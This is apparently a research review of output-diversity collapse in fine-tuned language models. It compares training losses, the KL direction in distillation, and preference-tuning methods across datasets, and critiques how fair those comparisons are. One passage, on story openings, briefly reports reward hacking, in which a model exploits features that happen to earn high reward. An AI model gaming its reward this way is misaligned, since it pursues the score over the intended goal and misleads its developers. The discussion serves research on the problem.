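On the short questions, changing the loss lowered Self-BLEU by about 23 points, and changing the dataset lowered it by about 1. The gap was much smaller on NoveltyBench, which uses prompts that invite many different answers and a classifier that judges whether answers differ in meaning. Changing the loss added about 1.6 distinct answers, and changing the dataset added about 0.9. The models trained on UltraFeedback also had lower usefulness scores on this benchmark, so some of their additional answers may have been worse.

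Comparing Alpaca with UltraFeedback is a weak test of data diversity because the datasets were not designed to differ in it. Several models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, but each prompt has only one response in the training set. H(Y | X), from the earlier decomposition, may be low in both datasets. Three of the losses, by contrast, were designed to preserve diversity. The experiment shows that the objective can have a large effect when the data stay the same, but the small gap between the datasets is little evidence of what ten responses per prompt would do.

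### How much of the gain is temperature

Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled every model in these tests at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a GEM model that reached its optimum would behave like a cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1/t, which is 1.43 for t = 0.7. Part of the gain from GEM and TOFU could therefore come from simply sampling a cross-entropy model at a higher temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two approaches lead to different models because SFT stops well before the optimum. That is plausible, but their tables do not include a cross-entropy model at a higher temperature, which would show how much the results differ.

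The tuning in the TOFU paper also favoured its own method. The settings for GEM and λ-PR came from the original papers, whereas those for focal loss and TOFU were chosen by testing on Mistral-12B. TOFU's advantage over GEM on short questions, which averages five points of Self-BLEU, might shrink if both were tuned the same way. Its advantage over cross-entropy is too large for tuning to explain.

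A sample of jokes illustrates the scores. When the cross-entropy version of Mistral-12B was asked ten times for a funny joke, three of its answers were about why scientists don't trust atoms and four were about a chicken going to a séance. The TOFU version produced a wider range of jokes, but several don't work, such as one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute collapse to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting of what the model learned in pretraining. As support, they cite the increases in diversity from focal loss, which targets the neglect, and GEM, which targets the forgetting. But both losses also weaken training on tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, and a model that changes less will keep more of its original variety whatever the cause of collapse. Learning less doesn't fully explain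 the increases, though, since TOFU raised the quality of Mistral-12B's story endings from 3.9 to 4.6, nearly as much as cross-entropy did.

### Whether the extra variety is useful

If the added variety includes good answers, repeated sampling should produce a correct one more often. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to GEM raised the entropy of the model's output from 0.42 to 0.76, while two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the input, left it at 0.41 and 0.43. On HumanEval, the chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM, so the extra variety included correct programs that the cross-entropy model rarely or never wrote. The two models' single answers were about equally good.

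Klypa and Cherednichenko found a similar pattern on mathematics in models they trained on 100,000 worked solutions. TOFU gave the highest chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but its average accuracy was lower than cross-entropy's in eight of them. For one Qwen model on GSM8K, using TOFU instead of cross-entropy raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 81.7% to 88.0% but lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%.

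These runs also used different temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the results of GEM and TOFU varied too much from run to run to compare, so Klypa and Cherednichenko lowered the temperature to 0.3 for both and left cross-entropy at 1. Flattening the distribution at every token is risky in a long calculation, where one bad token can make the answer wrong.

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, try to avoid this by encouraging diversity only where the text allows a choice. At each position they add up the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens. In the 30% of positions where this sum is lowest, they add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

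−log q + (q − 1/2)²

The SED-SFT paper describes its penalty as moving q, the probability of the correct token, towards 0.5. But with the paper's penalty weight of 1, the combined loss keeps falling until q = 1, because its derivative, (2q + 1)(q − 1)/q, is negative for all q below 1. The penalty multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by (1 − q)(1 + 2q), which is 0.28 when q is 0.9. So SED-SFT, like GEM and focal loss, slows the last part of the approach to certainty, but the loss is still lowest at q = 1.

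Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 20,000 mathematics examples and then applied GRPO to each with identical settings. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they measured Self-BLEU on problems from AIME, a hard school competition, and average accuracy over eight benchmarks. DFT, one of their baselines, weights each token by the model's confidence in it:

| Loss in SFT | Self-BLEU after SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
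|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0% | 37.7% |

DFT produced the most accurate model after SFT and the least accurate after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the idea that a narrow starting policy limits what reinforcement learning can find. The GEM result fits this idea less well. The GEM model was more varied than the cross-entropy model but finished three points behind it, so variety at the start does not guarantee a better result.

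SED-SFT's two-point advantage over cross-entropy is fragile. It almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues applied the penalty to 20% or 50% of positions instead of 30%, and at 80% SED-SFT did slightly worse than cross-entropy. The advantage was 1.2 points for the larger Qwen model.

*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mixed results. SFT includes no check of the model's own answers, so it cannot distinguish added variety that leads to valid solutions from noise. In the paper's experiments, a plain entropy bonus spread probability more evenly across tokens but did not improve the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts.

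### The direction of KL in distillation

Researchers cannot directly compare forward and reverse KL using ordinary SFT, because reverse KL requires the target distribution's probability for whatever the model produces, and a dataset contains only samples from that distribution. In distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's full distribution over the next token, so researchers can keep the same teacher and change only the divergence.

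A student flexible enough to match its teacher should reach the same solution with either divergence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this point about language models and added that the solutions differ once the loss includes an entropy bonus. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the two divergences also have nearly identical gradients when the student is close to the teacher. A student that has too few parameters or starts far from the teacher can still reach different solutions depending on the divergence.

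For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman derive an exact relation between the student's entropy and the teacher's. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector by a matrix, so scaling the matrix scales every logit. At a minimum of the loss, a tiny change of scale cannot change the loss to first order. This requires

Σ (q(a) − p(a)) · logit(a) = 0

on average over the training contexts, where p is the teacher and q the student. Each logit equals log q(a) plus a constant that cancels, so on average −Σ q log q equals −Σ p log q. The left side is the student's entropy. The right side is the cross-entropy, which is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. Hence, on average,

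entropy of student = entropy of teacher + KL(p‖q)

A student that has converged but cannot match its teacher is more uncertain than the teacher. Ordinary SFT is a special case of distillation in which the teacher is the process that produced the data.

Zucchet and Linderman found that the entropy of OLMo 2 models of several sizes closely matched their loss on the data they were last trained on, and that entropy fell during SFT. They attribute the fall to the low entropy of the fine-tuning data, since cross-entropy cannot leave a converged model less uncertain than its data. This supports the data explanation, and Springer and colleagues likewise describe SFT as biasing a model towards low-entropy data. It is also consistent with Klypa and Cherednichenko's results, because cross-entropy links a model's variety to that of its data, and losses such as GEM and TOFU weaken that link.

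The relation applies only to the training contexts. A model that has memorised one response per prompt can satisfy it with almost no entropy and may be overconfident on new prompts. The relation also concerns the entropy of single tokens, which O'Mahony and colleagues found can behave differently from the variety of whole answers. Wu and Farnia's finding that pretrained models generate less varied text than their training data doesn't contradict the relation, because they compared generated continuations, not next-token probabilities.

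Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In a small artificial model, Zucchet and Linderman found that it usually left the student with less entropy than the teacher, but raised entropy when the teacher spread its probability very widely or the student had too many contexts to learn. Mixtures of the two divergences changed entropy smoothly early in training but abruptly at convergence, so the same mixture can have different effects in short and long runs.

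Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 models of three sizes into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Practitioners often combine reverse KL with on-policy training, in which the student learns from its own answers, so either could have caused low diversity. Zucchet and Linderman therefore tested all four combinations of divergence and sampling. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Learning from its own answers raised the student's entropy by a third to a half as much as changing the divergence did. Each curve comes from a single run, but the order of the four combinations was the same for every teacher.

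The effect can build up when the teacher is a copy of the student given extra feedback about the task. The feedback makes the teacher's outputs less varied, the student learns to copy them, and the next teacher starts from this narrower student. When Olmo 3 7B Instruct was trained on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed with reverse KL but not with an even mixture of the two divergences. Updating the teacher slowly also prevented the collapse. This suggests that the objective matters most when a model generates its own training data, because a small bias in one round becomes part of the data for the next.

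Other distillation studies find the same direction of effect but differ on which divergence is better. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), recent methods tend to use reverse KL for its performance, although students trained with it are often more confident than their teachers and give less diverse output. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the two divergences using a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student. The student's cross-entropy on real text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. Forward KL has an advantage on this measure because it trains the student on a similar quantity, but the gap shows that the two students had not converged to the same distribution.

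### Story openings and emotional arcs

Most of the gains from new losses are in Self-BLEU or entropy, which can improve while a model keeps producing the same kind of content. Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that the vocabulary of the Olmo 3 stories grew richer as their content narrowed. NoveltyBench's classifier measures more than word overlap, but it compares short answers and cannot detect a repeated story structure.

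*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that emotional arcs and story openings became less varied, even under methods designed to preserve diversity. It tentatively attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit features that happen to earn a high reward. If people or reward models slightly prefer one type of opening, training can amplify that preference until most stories begin the same way.

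Rewarding different words would leave the preferred opening in place, because a model can word the same opening in many ways. The diagnosis concerns preference tuning, so it does not directly explain the SFT results. Nobody has yet tested whether TOFU or GEM widens the range of openings and arcs. A study with the same prompts and judges would show whether their gains extend beyond wording and short answers.

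## Comparing the size of the two effects

Most experiments on output diversity change only the data or only the objective, so they don't allow a comparison of the two effects. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports diversity for all 24 combinations of six training methods and four arrangements of the data. The same group later made the Olmo 3 comparison.

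### The domain-shift experiment

Domain shift means that a model faces a different kind of text from the one it learned preferences on. Here the source domain was Reddit posts with short summaries, for which people had labelled 92,000 preference pairs. The target domain was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which come with human-written highlights but no preference labels.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need paired responses. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and has no reference policy. KTO, ORPO and DPO learn offline, from a fixed set of responses, while PPO and GRPO learn online, from the model's own samples.

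Each model went through SFT and then one of the five preference methods, starting from the SFT model. The "SFT" results come from models that stopped after the first stage. The data arrangements were:

- Reddit: both stages used human data from Reddit.
- News: SFT used the human highlights of news articles, and preference tuning used the Reddit pairs.
- Mixed: SFT used both kinds of human summary, and preference tuning used the Reddit pairs.
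- Teacher: both stages used news summaries by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

For the last arrangement, the teacher wrote three summaries of each article at a temperature of 0.7. Each summary was the preferred response in a pair, with the human-written highlights as the rejected response. SFT used only the teacher's summaries, and the online methods used the pairs to train their reward model.

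Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only for Llama-3.1-8B and only on news articles. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles at a temperature of 1. Semantic diversity, the mean embedding distance between summaries of the same article, was:

| Data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
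| Mixed | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Teacher | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

### Why neither effect has a single size

Changing the data from Reddit to the teacher's summaries lowers diversity by 0.39 under SFT and by 0.17 under DPO. Changing the method from SFT to DPO lowers it by 0.22 on the Reddit data and makes no measurable difference on the teacher's data.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Its size here is 0.22, which is both 0.39 − 0.17 and 0.22 − 0. Which factor appears to matter more therefore depends on which of the four models researchers compare. If they test the objective on Reddit data and the data under DPO, the objective has the larger effect (0.22 against 0.17), but if they test the objective on teacher data and the data under SFT, the data does (0.39 against 0).

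Part of the interaction could come from the scale, since a distance of 0.07 can't fall much further. But the interaction remains when the changes are compared as ratios. DPO roughly halves diversity on Reddit data, and the measure could register a similar halving on teacher data, from 0.07 to about 0.035. Distinct n-grams (EAD) show the same pattern, falling from 0.86 with SFT to 0.75 with DPO on Reddit data but barely changing on teacher data, from 0.51 to 0.52. Karouzos and colleagues later found a similar pattern in the Olmo 3 models, where DPO reduced diversity far less in the lineage that SFT had already narrowed.

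On teacher data, the online methods PPO and GRPO score 0.15 and 0.18 above SFT and DPO, an average gain of about 0.17. PPO scores almost the same on Reddit data (0.21) as on teacher data (0.22). Relative to SFT, it lowers diversity by 0.25 on Reddit data and raises it by 0.15 on teacher data, so the direction of the objective's effect depends on the data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity and suggest that exploration is the reason. Their conclusion fits the teacher data, but on Reddit data PPO gave the least varied summaries of all six methods.

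The gain on teacher data is surprising because PPO and GRPO started from the SFT model that scored 0.07, and the bandit result of Dang and colleagues predicts no widening. But that result assumes that all good answers get equal rewards, and the learned reward model may have favoured some summaries that the SFT model rarely wrote.

Some of the added variety may also come from poor summaries. GPT-5-nano, used as a judge, preferred the model's summaries to the human highlights 83% of the time after SFT, 61% after PPO and 80% after GRPO. GRPO is therefore the better evidence that an objective can restore variety on narrow data, because quality by this measure fell by only three points.

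### What else changed with the data

The 0.39 fall in diversity does not isolate the effect of data diversity, because teacher labelling changed the writer, the style and the domain together. The model trained on human news highlights allows a rough split between domain and writer. Diversity falls from 0.46 to 0.30 when the SFT data changes from Reddit summaries to human highlights, and from 0.30 to 0.07 when it changes from human highlights to the teacher's summaries. About 0.16 of the fall is therefore associated with the domain and 0.23 with the writer.

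This split might differ if a researcher changed the writer first. Testing that would require a student trained on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts, and the diversity scores don't include one.

Probably not all of the lost variety measured by the 0.16 was useful. The model trained on Reddit summaries was writing about news for the first time, and the judge preferred its summaries to the human highlights only 36% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained on human highlights. Some of the variety in the Reddit-trained model's output presumably came from uncertainty about what a news summary should look like.

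The 0.23 is better evidence that less diverse training data makes a model's output less diverse, but changing the writer also changes several other things. The teacher wrote flowing prose, while the human highlights are clipped statements. The teacher also wrote three summaries of each article, so its data had more responses per prompt than the human data, yet the student trained on it had much less diverse output. Extra responses add little diversity when one model writes them all from the same prompt at a low temperature.

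Dataset size is a less likely explanation. The news corpus had 287,000 examples, about three times as many as the Reddit data, but cutting the teacher data by 90% hardly changed the win rates of the offline models. Karouzos and colleagues give no diversity scores for the reduced teacher data.

SFT and DPO models also differ in more than their objective, because a DPO model has had a second stage of training on additional data. After SFT on news highlights, none of the offline methods moved the win rate by more than about two points in either domain, and none changed diversity. After SFT on mixed data, DPO raised the win rate on Reddit posts from 62% to 88% and cut diversity from 0.31 to 0.21, while KTO and ORPO changed neither by much. Diversity may therefore have stayed the same after SFT on news highlights because preference tuning barely altered those models, rather than because the objective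 has no effect on diversity. KTO's learning rate was also less than a tenth of DPO's, according to the paper's appendix, which could explain why KTO models stayed so close to their SFT starting points.

Preference pairs also complicate the comparison, because DPO on teacher data learns to prefer the teacher's summary to a person's. The loss therefore pushes the model away from human writing, and the model's narrow output comes from the pairs as well as from the text that SFT imitates.

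### The template copied from the teacher

Karouzos and colleagues illustrate the collapse with summaries of three unrelated articles, on food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football. The DPO model trained on teacher data began all three with "The article discusses" and then reported what "the author" argues, advises or describes. The DPO model trained on Reddit data gave blunt advice about the food fads and mentioned a stray cat called Arthur in its summary of the island article.

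The template appeared in about 10% of the student's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's. The student seems to have learned to use it about as often as the teacher did, which is what cross-entropy training should produce when it works well. This supports the view that the narrowness came from the data.

But the template can't explain most of the fall in semantic diversity. Nine in ten summaries don't use it. It also makes summaries of different articles alike, while the diversity score compares summaries of the same article. A model could open every summary with the same words and still choose different points from an article each time. Testing whether the teacher's summaries of a single article also vary as little as the students' would require sampling the teacher 16 times per article and computing the same score, because the published scores cover only the students.

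### The three readings of the claim

The claim that data matter more than the objective could be about range, variance or limit, and the 24 scores can be used to check all three.

Measured by range, training data affect diversity more than the training objective does. Averaged over the six methods, diversity runs from 0.13 on teacher data to 0.33 on Reddit data, a range of 0.20. Averaged over the four data arrangements, it runs from 0.21 for DPO to 0.30 for GRPO, a range of 0.10.

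The variance reading gives the same order. Data account for 62% of the variance among the 24 scores, the objective for 10% and the interaction for 28%. Without the teacher data, however, the order reverses:

| Scores included | Data | Objective | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four data arrangements | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| Human data only | 12% | 45% | 43% |

The comparison of ranges also reverses when it covers only the three human arrangements, where the data averages differ by 0.05 and the objective averages by 0.11. The advantage of data in this experiment therefore depends on one dataset, which is about as narrow as a dataset written by a single teacher can be. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared SFT losses on two fairly similar datasets and found that the loss had a much larger effect than the data.

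The results support a data limit on diversity only for methods that train directly on the teacher's text, which ended up about equally narrow whatever their loss. With teacher data, SFT and the offline methods scored 0.08 or less, but PPO and GRPO reached 0.22 and 0.25 after starting from the same narrow SFT model. GRPO on teacher data was slightly more varied than DPO on Reddit data.

The experiment used standard objectives and did not include any designed to protect diversity, such as the SFT losses GEM and TOFU. Adding those could widen the range of output diversity across objectives, and adding pairs chosen for variety could widen it across datasets.

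### Evidence from win rates

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that "the adaptation strategy is more influential than the alignment objective", where adaptation strategy means which data a model trains on and at which stage. Although this seems to favour data, it is based on win rates, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's response to a human reference.

For summaries, changing the training data raised win rates more than changing the objective did. With SFT alone, switching from Reddit data to teacher data raised the win rate on news from 36% to 83%. Keeping the Reddit data and adding GRPO raised it to 59%. But win rates don't measure diversity, and the teacher data, which raised them most, also lowered diversity most.

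The win rate may also reward a student for imitating the teacher. In a check on 200 news articles, the judge preferred the teacher's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time. People agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time on questions and answers about engineering and cooking, but this validation did not include summaries.

### Objectives compared on shared data

Other experiments compare preference methods on the same data without deliberately varying its diversity. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to the same LLaMA-7B model, using one combined set of instruction and safety preferences. The average of three diversity measures was similar for all methods. By embedding distance alone, every method except ORPO produced less varied outputs than SFT.

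Janiak and colleagues suggest that the gaps may be small because the model had trained only on instruction-following data. If so, this is another interaction between data and objective, and the gaps might be larger with a different dataset. They propose varying the training data next. Their baseline also differs from the other models in its data, because its SFT stage included no safety examples.

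The study of school materials by Tan and colleagues gives a clearer case. They trained two assistant models on human-written maths problems and essay feedback, using either SFT or DPO. In the DPO pairs, the human text was the preferred response and a model's text the rejected one, the reverse of the teacher-labelled news pairs. They computed Self-BLEU, where lower means more varied, only on outputs that passed quality checks:

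| Training | Maths, Llama | Maths, Qwen | Feedback, Llama | Feedback, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SFT | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Tan and colleagues report that SFT lowered average Self-BLEU by 12.6% and DPO by 10.9%, although the fall for SFT calculated from the individual scores is only about 7%. Despite the similar reported averages, the two objectives are not interchangeable, because their effects differed by task. For both models, DPO produced more varied maths problems than SFT but less varied feedback.

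In the feedback task, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero very early because human and model comments differ so much in style that the model could easily distinguish them. When a model can minimize a preference loss through style alone, the loss does little to make its content more varied.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test has to train a model on every combination of dataset and objective. For the news summaries, this requires at least four datasets: human and teacher summaries of Reddit posts, and human and teacher summaries of news. Every model must also go through the same number of training stages. The test would compare SFT with other losses for demonstrations, such as GEM, and DPO with other losses for preference pairs.

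The outputs being compared must be of similar quality, or mistakes will add to the measured diversity. Tan and colleagues therefore removed unacceptable outputs before measuring diversity. Three judge models rated each output, and the researchers resolved disagreements by hand for the maths problems and mostly with a fourth model for the feedback. They also drew equal numbers of human and model outputs for each topic. The filter matters because only 76% of the Llama model's maths problems were solvable after DPO. For summaries, a researcher could compare models with equal win rates, provided the judge doesn't simply prefer the teacher's style.

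The data need several doses of diversity, because the endpoints reveal little about what happens between them. Suppose a share m of the training summaries for each article comes from a teacher and the rest from people, and the student imitates the mixture perfectly. If D_h is the average distance between two human summaries, D_t between two teacher summaries, and D_ht between one of each, the student's diversity is

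(1 − m)² D_h + m² D_t + 2m(1 − m) D_ht

With D_h = 0.30 and D_t = 0.07, as in the SFT results, and an invented D_ht of 0.35, a half-and-half mixture has a diversity of 0.27, which is most of the human level. For cosine distance, D_ht is never smaller than the average of D_h and D_t, so the mixture is always at least as diverse as a straight line between the endpoints would predict. An experiment that tests only all-human and all-teacher data could easily make a modest share of teacher text look much more harmful to diversity than it is.

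Li and colleagues built a graded scale of this kind in their macro-to-micro study, but only to measure performance. Some changes to the data make little difference on such a scale. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, human data scored 89.15 out of 100 for lexical variety and model-written data scored 79.60, while the size of the models that wrote the data made no significant difference. Choosing teachers of different sizes would therefore have been a weak way to vary the data.

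The penalty for moving away from the reference policy must also be equally strong across methods, and using the same coefficient β doesn't ensure this. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The domain-shift experiment used a coefficient of 0.1 for DPO, KTO and GRPO, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of samples, and DPO never computes a separate reward. The same coefficient can therefore keep one model closer to its reference policy than another.

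Varying the coefficient of the KL penalty can by itself cover almost the whole range of diversity. *SuperHF* (2023) trained a model repeatedly on its own highest-scoring answers. Without a KL penalty, the model's answers became very similar. With a coefficient of 0.35, their similarity was almost the same as before training, and the reward was slightly lower. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which adds a reward for novelty to RLHF, also found that raising the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 made the outputs more varied and lowered the reward. The novelty reward increased diversity at both settings, and this comparison is fairer than one made at a single coefficient.

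According to a theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point helps if the starting model is already capable and hinders learning if it is weak. A comparison should therefore run each objective at several penalty strengths and compare diversity at equal reward or at equal distance from the starting model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its method with PPO by plotting reward against KL divergence over a range of coefficients. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep the measured divergence below 6 but did not do this for the other methods.

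Finally, each combination needs repeated training runs. Karouzos and colleagues fixed their random seeds, which makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much they would change with another seed. Janiak and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the prompts, which doesn't account for randomness in training.

Random variation between training runs can be as large as the effect under study. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of tool use in small models, crossed the diversity of the training text with the learning rate and gave every model the same number of training steps. Two runs that differed only in their seed were 2.4 percentage points apart in correct tool use, as much as the effect of learning rate on models trained on the diverse text.

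Measuring an interaction takes more repeated runs than measuring a simple effect, because an interaction combines four scores instead of two. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the interaction 0.06. With that much noise, the interaction of 0.22 between SFT and DPO would still be clearly detectable, but the gap of 0.03 between PPO and GRPO on teacher data would not.

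Testing four datasets, three objectives and three penalty strengths, with three runs of each combination, would require training 108 models. That is a large but feasible number, since the study of political-party preferences in Llama-3.1-8B involved training nearly 300.
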